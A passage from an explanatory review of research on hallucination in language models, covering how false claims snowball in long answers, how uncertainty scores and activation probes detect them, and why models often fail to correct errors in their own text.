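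The assumption of a constant error rate makes the formula too pessimistic. Most tokens in a biography are easy to predict, and only a few, such as the digits of a year, decide whether a claim is true. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose two error rates, one for k "key" tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which about 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others are always right, its chance of being correct is 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, the chance would be 0.004%. The researchers also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which would slow the decline further, though they have not fitted their model to data. Such slow growth seems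 doubtful for a biography, where nearly every sentence adds a fact. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance of being correct still declines exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly than if every token were key.

A text that contains a false sentence can't become correct as a whole again, but its later sentences can still be true. Miranda suggests describing this second kind of recovery with two states, on track and off track, and a probability r of returning at each step. If e is the probability of going off track at each step, the process is on track for a share r/(e + r) of its steps in the long run. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that share is about 91%, and it doesn't keep falling as the text gets longer. Miranda is mainly concerned with systems that have an outside checker to reject bad steps, such as a program that verifies proofs. Experiments are needed to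 find out whether a model recovers without one.

### Planting errors on purpose

Errors can occur together without one causing another, because a model may make many independent errors about an obscure subject. A better test of causation is to plant errors in a text and measure what the model writes next.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a very easy task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

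Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored only the latest addition, so earlier wrong totals did not count against the model again. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the conversation's length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were no more resistant to earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before each reply were unaffected by them. The researchers suspect that training is the cause, because a model learns to continue a text in keeping with what it already contains, including errors.

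*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of earlier errors in more detail. Its benchmark, SALT, has six main tasks with long answers, including multiplying matrices, predicting the output of Python code and listing certain words in a passage. A program computes the one correct answer in advance, so no person or model has to judge the results. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time.

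That figure is a correlation, and the scoring may inflate it. SALT compares answers position by position, so a single omitted item can make all the later ones count as wrong. Amit and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on one task, in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). No letter of the right answer depends on any other. They changed some of the letters a model had already written, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had it write the next one again. Three results bear on revision:

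- Errors anywhere in the earlier answer mattered, not just recent ones. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten.
- Planting errors did more harm than correcting errors did good.
- Longer answers were less accurate even at the same level of earlier correctness, but 95% of this decline came within the first 67 letters.

Amit and colleagues did not vary length directly, so their length result is an adjusted correlation. The size of the effect may also be different in prose. In a long copying task, the letters already written help the model keep its place, so a wrong letter can make it lose its place in a way that a wrong birth year would not.

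The two studies differ on reasoning models. Amit and colleagues found that these models also did worse after earlier mistakes, but they did not plant the errors, so the models may have done worse because the problems were harder. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point, though only for simple sums.

### Long factual answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for snowballing in ordinary factual prose. It tested 11 assistants from three open model families (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3), none using a reasoning mode. The assistants wrote biographies, answers to LongFact-style prompts, and descriptions of people and things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. A Claude model split these texts into claims and checked them, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

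Chakrabarti then estimated the share of claims that were unsupported at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end. The first two columns of figures below are Chakrabarti's results for Qwen3 on the LongFact-style prompts, and the last two are calculated from them. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points |
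|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32 | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start, so the table does not support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. Chakrabarti bases that conclusion on the relative rise, which tends to grow with size. Much of this growth comes from dividing by a smaller starting rate, and the rise in percentage points does not increase steadily with size. Reliability does decline within answers at nearly every size, but snowballing is not the only possible cause. Writers who begin with the best-known facts reach more obscure ones later, and a model imitating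 them will too.

Comparing neighbouring claims tests snowballing more directly. Chakrabarti divided the rate of unsupported claims immediately after an unsupported claim by the rate immediately after a supported one. The main comparison used only answers with both kinds of claim, to reduce the influence of hard topics.

| Qwen3 size | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
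|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio also stayed above 1 when the model always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't fully explain the effect. In models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, an unsupported claim makes the next claim 20 or 21 percentage points more likely to be unsupported, and the ratio grows with model size because the base rate falls. Still, half of the claims that follow an unsupported one in the 8-billion-parameter model's answers are supported. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers cannot remove every difference in difficulty, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure part of a person's life.

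### Bias and risk

To find out what happens between one false claim and the next, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger reference model, usually a larger one from the same family. For each candidate token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the reference model's. Averaging over the tokens the model might write gives

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

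The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, where bias is the average disagreement. The second is the *risk*, which measures how much the disagreement varies across candidates. The equation holds for any random quantity, so only the measurements of the two terms are new.

Suppose 1931 and 1934 are the only possible birth years for Kordahl. The model gives each a probability of 50%, but the reference model gives 90% to 1931 and 10% to 1934. Then δ is −0.59 for 1931 and 1.61 for 1934. The bias is 0.51, its square is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. Most of the squared disagreement is risk, because δ depends heavily on which year the model writes.

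Bias and risk, the two parts of the squared disagreement, both shrink as models grow, but risk shrinks more slowly. Its share rises from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty all jump at the first unsupported claim in an answer. Half of the increase in uncertainty disappears in less than one token, whereas the standard deviation of δ, the square root of the risk, takes three to five tokens to fall by the same proportion. Chakrabarti argues that the model enters a confident but precarious state that leads to the next false claim. But three to five tokens is only a few words, and the risk then settles only slightly above its earlier level.

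The study also tests an intervention in which the reference model runs alongside the smaller model. When the reference model assigns a high probability to a token and the smaller model assigns it a lower one, a controller adjusts the smaller model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. This makes candidates with unusually high or low δ less likely while keeping the average disagreement fixed, so it reduces risk but not bias. Across six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Answers stayed the same length and contained roughly as many claims. Increasing the risk instead did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, which suggests that the benefit did not come from just disturbing the text.

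These figures are an upper bound, as Chakrabarti acknowledges, because the method needs a stronger model at every step and the study reports the best setting for each model. The intervention also doesn't isolate snowballing, because the controller acted throughout the answer and could prevent a later false claim directly, whether or not an earlier one had made it more likely.

A second version intervened only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. But Chakrabarti chose cases in which the second claim had been false in the original run. Since half of the 8-billion-parameter model's claims after a false one are supported, sampling again without the intervention might have prevented many of these false claims. The planted-error experiments remain the stronger evidence that one error causes another, although their tasks are less like writing a biography.

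### Why follow-on errors may be harder to detect

Follow-on errors are especially hard to detect by measuring uncertainty. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which is high when several sampled answers differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, the average score was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that started a run of false claims. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

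A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore miss more of the follow-on claims. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model's renewed confidence, but the test's design could also explain it. The test compares each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. If none of them mentions the claim, they all count as neutral, and the score is low even though no answer confirms the claim. Odd details that follow from an earlier mistake are likely to be missing from the other answers. The comparison of scores also leaves out true claims, so it does not show how much worse the detector becomes at telling true from false.

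SALT provides a broader test, using scores that come mostly from token probabilities. Amit and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within a single answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. Reasoning made answers more accurate but the scores worse at separating correct items from incorrect ones.

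Passing a text from one model to another can also hide errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows 346 planted false claims through a four-stage chain of models. Detectors caught 70.5% of them at every stage, but caught another 10.7% only at the first stage.

### Whether the order of writing matters

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination does not come from predicting one word at a time. Their bound would apply equally to a model that produced a page all at once, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time. They allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

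The bound and the evidence for snowballing are compatible, partly because they count errors differently. In the bound, a text is an error if it contains at least one falsehood. A biography that gives the wrong birth year for a scientist is already an error. If it also gives the wrong age at which she earned her doctorate, it is still one error in the bound, but it now contains two false claims. The bound can therefore explain why the first false claim appears, while snowballing affects how many follow it.

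Some snowballing would occur even if the model didn't write from left to right. In real biographies, ages agree with birth years, so a model that fits real text well will pair the birth year 1934 with the age 24, whichever it writes first. The prime-number errors do depend on the order of writing, because the model gave its answer before doing the calculation.

Asking the model about a claim separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, can expose an error that it made only to stay consistent with its earlier text. But deleting a false claim doesn't remove the error if a linked claim still implies it. For example, if a reviser deletes "born in 1934" and keeps "finished her doctorate in 1958, at 24", readers can still work out the wrong birth year.

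## What a model can tell about its own false claims

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about each one separately, but in an ordinary draft nobody has marked which claims are false. The reviser therefore has to give each claim a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be true, and flag claims that score below a threshold. The score can come from token probabilities, the model's answers to questions about the claim, repeated samples or the model's internal activations.

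AUROC measures how well a score ranks true claims above false ones, but it does not measure calibration. If a model gave each of the seven claims in Kordahl's biography a score of 71%, the scores would be calibrated, because five of the seven are true, but their AUROC would be 0.5 and they could not help find the two errors. If it instead gave every true claim 99% and every false one 98%, the scores would be badly calibrated, but their AUROC would be 1 and a threshold of 98.5% would separate the true claims from the false ones. Detection therefore depends mostly on ranking, though calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold.

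### Token probabilities

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model has already computed while writing. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested several versions on text by GPT-3. For a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, two of the scores are

average = −(1/J) × Σ log pⱼ, maximum = max(−log pⱼ).

Another score, entropy, also takes account of the words that the model did not pick. At each position it is

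H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

summed over every word w that could come next. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts nearly all its probability on "footballer", so the entropy is low. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. In Kordahl's biography, the token 1934 had a probability of 20% and contributes 1.6 to these sums, whereas a token with a probability of 95% contributes 0.05. The average can hide one doubtful year in a long sentence, but the maximum picks it out.

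GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators judged 73% of their 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false. Flagging sentences at random would therefore be right 73% of the time. Ranking them by token probability raised the average precision to 83%, a modest gain.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the words are, and a false statement can be very predictable. For example, a model that has written a false birth year will almost certainly write the matching false age. A true statement can also have a low probability because it can be worded in many ways. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), small models often answer multiple-choice questions immediately and give each token a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. In those cases, a probability threshold can't separate wrong answers from right ones.

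Post-training also makes entropy harder to interpret, because a well-trained refusal is as predictable as a well-known fact. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy cannot distinguish the two, and that the signal is reversed on questions about citations.

### Asking the model

An assistant can also state how confident it is. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The labels ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76. The labels were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for token probabilities.

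Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a method that also works with base models. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". It applies to the answer as a whole, so it depends less on the answer's wording.

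Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, and its probabilities were well calibrated if the prompt included worked examples. Larger models did better. All of them tended to overestimate how likely their own answers were to be right, but showing a model several of its other answers before asking about one of them helped considerably. For example, a model asked whether 1934 is the right year can compare it with 1929 and 1931 if the prompt lists those too.

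Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. This worked well on questions like those in training. On other tasks, the estimates partly separated easy questions from hard ones but were poorly calibrated.

All these methods draw on the same stored information that produced the answer. If a model learned a wrong birth year from its training data, it is likely to give that year as an answer and then to mark it correct when asked to check.

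### Comparing repeated samples

Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT method needs only the model's text. To check a biography, the model writes 20 more biographies of the same person at a temperature of 1. For each sentence in the original, a language model then answers whether each new biography supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. A high score means that the new biographies contradict the sentence or leave its content out.

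If 4 of 20 new biographies say that Kordahl was born in 1934, a sentence with that year scores 0.8. "Norwegian botanist" might appear in all 20 and score 0. But if the true year is 1931 and only 3 of the 20 give it, it scores 0.85, worse than the false year. The method can show that the model has no stable answer, but not which answer is right.

On the GPT-3 passages, Manakul and colleagues detected false sentences considerably better with this method than with token probabilities. The method requires generating 20 extra texts and checking each sentence against every one of them. The smaller models of the time could not reliably make the yes/no comparison. A sentence with one false claim and three true ones gets a single score, and an obscure true detail scores badly if the other samples omit it.

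Semantic entropy is a more exact version of the same idea, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The model answers a question several times, and a second program groups answers with the same meaning. It puts two answers in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of the answers s that express it:

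p(c) = Σ p(s), for all s in c.

Semantic entropy is then the entropy over meanings instead of over exact wordings:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

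−0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.33.

The lower figure is the better description, since the uncertainty was mostly between two ways of saying the same thing. If token probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of samples in each group instead. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, a model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

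Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared semantic entropy with other methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy. They also adapted it to biographies, where resampling a paragraph is not enough because the new version may describe the person's family instead of her career. Their program splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer, such as "When was Ines Kordahl born?". The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

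Grouping samples by meaning can be difficult. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a satellite television service that launched on 1 October 1998. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the program put them in different groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. This is a practical problem for biographies, which contain many dates.

### Probes for invented names and dates

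While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a label from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

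In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references while a model writes. To get long answers with a label on every token, they had models answer thousands of detailed questions about people, science, court cases and publications. A Claude model with web search then marked each name, date or reference as supported or not. An item's score is the highest probe score of any token in it, because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

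The results for Llama-3.3-70B show how much harder it is to find false items in long answers. The middle column gives the share of false items that each method finds when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones.

| Score | AUROC, long answers | False items found, long answers | AUROC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
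| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights that the researchers train together with the probe. They change the model slightly, though a penalty during training can keep its writing almost the same. Probes also need training on long text, because those trained only on trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers.

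Even the best probe would make many mistakes if used to edit text. If 20 of the 100 names and dates in a text are false, it would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 true ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. In another test, the researchers stopped the model and had it output "I don't know" as soon as any token scored too high. Reducing hallucinations by a useful amount this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

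Some of these apparent mistakes may be faults in the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them but rejected 16% of the unaltered details. A more basic limitation is that many false claims contain no invented item. "Kordahl took her doctorate at Bergen" would be false even though the person, the degree and the university are all real.

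A probe trained on one model's activations can also check another model's text, if the first model reads that text. The AUROC is usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text, so most of the signal does not depend on the model having written the text. Larger models are generally better checkers than smaller ones.

### Known and unknown names

Some of the information that probes use seems to appear as soon as a model reads a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to look for features that were active on one class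 of names but not the other.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter assistant, the assistant refused almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. It normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in larger models.

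The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the assistant. This suggests that the model learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and that post-training connects this distinction to refusing. A base model can therefore have an internal signal that it lacks information about Kordahl and still write a confident biography of her.

A feature that concerns a name is too coarse for revision, because a model may recognise a scientist and get her nationality right but her birth year wrong. The experiment also left out names for which the model got just one fact right, and a biography of a minor figure is likely to be such a mixed case.

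### Flagging errors and fixing them

Kumaran and colleagues measured how well one model detects and corrects its own errors. Gemma 3 27B briefly answered 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and had it label the answer correct (Y) or incorrect (N). Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its label, and asked it for the correct answer. The temperature was zero throughout, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

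The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. When it checked its answers, it endorsed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. On its second attempt, it answered 79.2% correctly. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong ones it had endorsed. In both groups, only about a third of the changed answers became correct.

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the line break right after the answer. The model processes this token before it reaches the request to check, so its activations can depend only on the question and the answer. The probe predicted which wrong answers the model would flag with an AUROC of 0.96. For the same prediction, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis, and token probabilities were close to chance.

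The figure of 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted the model's verdict, not the truth of the answer, so the probe would not help catch errors that the model went on to endorse. The figure shows that the model's verdict is largely determined by the end of the answer, before anyone asks for it.

Predicting which errors the model could fix was much harder. Among 856 wrong answers that it changed, the same activations predicted successful changes with an AUROC of only 0.61. Stated confidence and the strength of the Y or N verdict both had AUROCs close to 0.5. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave a similar result, with 0.68 for the activations. The activations do contain some information about which errors the model can fix, as the researchers emphasise, but a reviser that relied on it would often choose wrongly.

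Writing an answer can be compared to recall, and checking it to recognition. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say Sydney, then see it written down and realise it is wrong, whether or not they remember Canberra. Similarly, a model has to produce an answer from the question alone, but it can check that answer by processing the question and the complete answer together. This may give a different result even though the stored information is the same.

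Token probabilities can reveal an error even at temperature zero, contrary to part of the argument for this comparison. That argument relies on the fact that the model has by definition picked the answer with the highest probability, but the highest probability can still be low. If 1934 has 20% and every other year has less, the model's own probabilities imply that 1934 is probably wrong. In this experiment, token probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. The better evidence for a separate checking process is that these probabilities hardly predicted which wrong answers the model would flag.

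An intervention supports the idea that the activations after the answer matter. The researchers scrambled the answer in the checking prompt, which removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell right from wrong. Restoring the original activations in a middle layer, only at the line break after the answer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing only those activations from an intact prompt had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

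Gemma was far better at rejecting wrong answers it had not written. GPT-4o supplied false answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt attributed them to a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This does not establish that Gemma favours its own work, because its own errors came from questions it could not answer, whereas it had correctly answered most of the questions given to GPT-4o.

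### What flagging does to 1,000 answers

At these rates, 755 of 1,000 answers are right and 245 are wrong. The model flags about 78 of the wrong answers (32%) and about 15 of the right ones (2%). Deleting everything it flags leaves 740 right answers and 167 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 755 | 245 | 24.5% |
| Flagged answers deleted | 740 | 167 | 18.4% |
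| Second attempt at every question | 792 | 208 | 20.8% |

About 84% of the flags are justified, so the model rarely deletes a right answer. But it does not flag 167 wrong answers, and these would remain even if it corrected every error it flagged. Someone with access to the probabilities of Y and N could flag every answer for which Y is not nearly certain. This would catch more errors but also delete more right answers, and the AUROC summarizes how favourable that tradeoff is.

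These rates come from short answers to separate questions. The signals tend to be weaker in long factual text, as they were for Llama-3.3-70B. In SALT's tests, many confidence scores ranked the items within a single answer little better than chance.

### False claims that a model repeats with confidence

The hardest errors to detect are those that a model gives every time, with high probability, and endorses when asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as the answer at temperature zero. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling therefore misses a growing share of their remaining errors.

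Kalai and colleagues ran a SimpleQA experiment in which models abstained if two of their answers differed. The results allow a rough estimate of how often stronger models repeat their errors. Subtracting each model's score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, this share fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, so about a third of its errors remained. About a third also remained for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but about two thirds remained for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures probably overestimate the share of fully consistent errors, because comparing more than two answers would have exposed some of the remaining errors.

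Some consistent errors are misconceptions that the model learned from its corpus. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The wrong answers were slightly less consistent than the right ones, but the difference was too small to be useful.

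Other confident errors occur even though the model can produce the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time and then changed the surrounding text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these cases the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training made the model more confident in such errors. The most confident 20% or so had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the assistant version.

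A follow-up, *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), put the share of these confident errors at 9% to 43% and found that methods for reducing hallucination failed on them disproportionately often. Both studies used prompts likely to cause errors, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The results show that a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it has the right one stored, in which case a differently worded question could recover it.

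Kim and colleagues estimated how many errors can be corrected by rewording the question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with ten paraphrases of each. Of the questions that the models got wrong at first, 62% got a right answer in at least one version and 36% got only confident wrong answers. When some of the prompts also allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share with only confident wrong answers fell to 4%, because the models expressed uncertainty about most of those questions. The remaining errors were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct.

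Tan and colleagues measured how much worse each kind of score performs on self-consistent errors. They tested the probes on a different set of questions from the one used to train them. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
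| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because the entropy is zero when all the samples agree on a false answer, and no right answer can score lower. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because neither method depends on how much the samples vary. Both lose accuracy, but the probes remain well above chance, so a model's activations can contain evidence against an answer that it gives every time.

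The improvement in the last row comes from giving the answer to another model. Consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) notes that agreement among samples from one model is not independent evidence. A second model can provide partly independent evidence, although two models that learned the same misconception from similar text will still agree.

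## Why models overlook errors in their own text

A model may leave a false claim in its text because it lacks the knowledge to reject it, or because it has the knowledge but does not use it. A better prompt or extra training could help in the second case but not in the first. Gemma endorsed 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, which fits either explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers show a model the same error twice, once as its own text and once as someone else's.

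### The same error in two places

A chat assistant receives a conversation as a series of turns, each with a role label such as "user" or "assistant". Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors under one label or the other. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. The wording of the error is identical. For each model,

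blind-spot rate = 1 − A_model / A_user,

where A_model is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn, and A_user is the share when the error is in the user's turn. A rate of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference. A rate of 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own turn, although it corrects some of the same errors in the user's.

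The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes made by language models. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models, none using a reasoning mode.

| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91% | 50% | 96% |
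| Word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%, so the non-reasoning models could have corrected most of these errors but usually didn't. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

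Every item contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Half of the trivial questions, such as which of two numbers is smaller, have only two possible answers, so any change of answer is a correction.

In addition, nobody asks the model to check its answer, and the usual next step after finishing one is to end the turn. The 64.5% figure measures how seldom models correct themselves unprompted, which is a different task from rereading a draft on request. Tsui warns that the figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

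### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. Developers prefer polished answers, so the examples they train models on rarely include a mistake and its correction. In five ordinary post-training datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 correction words. Kalai and Vempala made a similar point about pretraining text.

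To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Fewer than 2% came from mathematical sources, yet the average blind-spot rate on the three mathematical test sets fell by 76%, from 90% to 22%. Part of this fall occurred because the trained model became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn on two of the three sets, which by itself lowers the blind-spot rate. But the main change was a real improvement in correcting errors in the model's own turn, where accuracy on word problems rose from 2% to 36%.

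The experiment shows that a few examples can teach a model to correct itself. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, since adding them could fix it even if it had another cause.

### The role label

The role label could stop a model from using its knowledge. Tsui compared a model's activations at the end of the same error in the two positions and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own turn raised accuracy on word problems from 2% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 19% to 61% in Qwen2.5-7B. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

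Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the label in a setting closer to revision, because they asked the model to check its work. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and kept only problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In four of the five versions, they repeated the claim just before this instruction, each time in a different form: a plain user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator, or a system message marked as memory. Each combination of model and task had 30 problems. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models tested, judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim.

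| Model and task | Instruction only | With the most effective copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% (user) |
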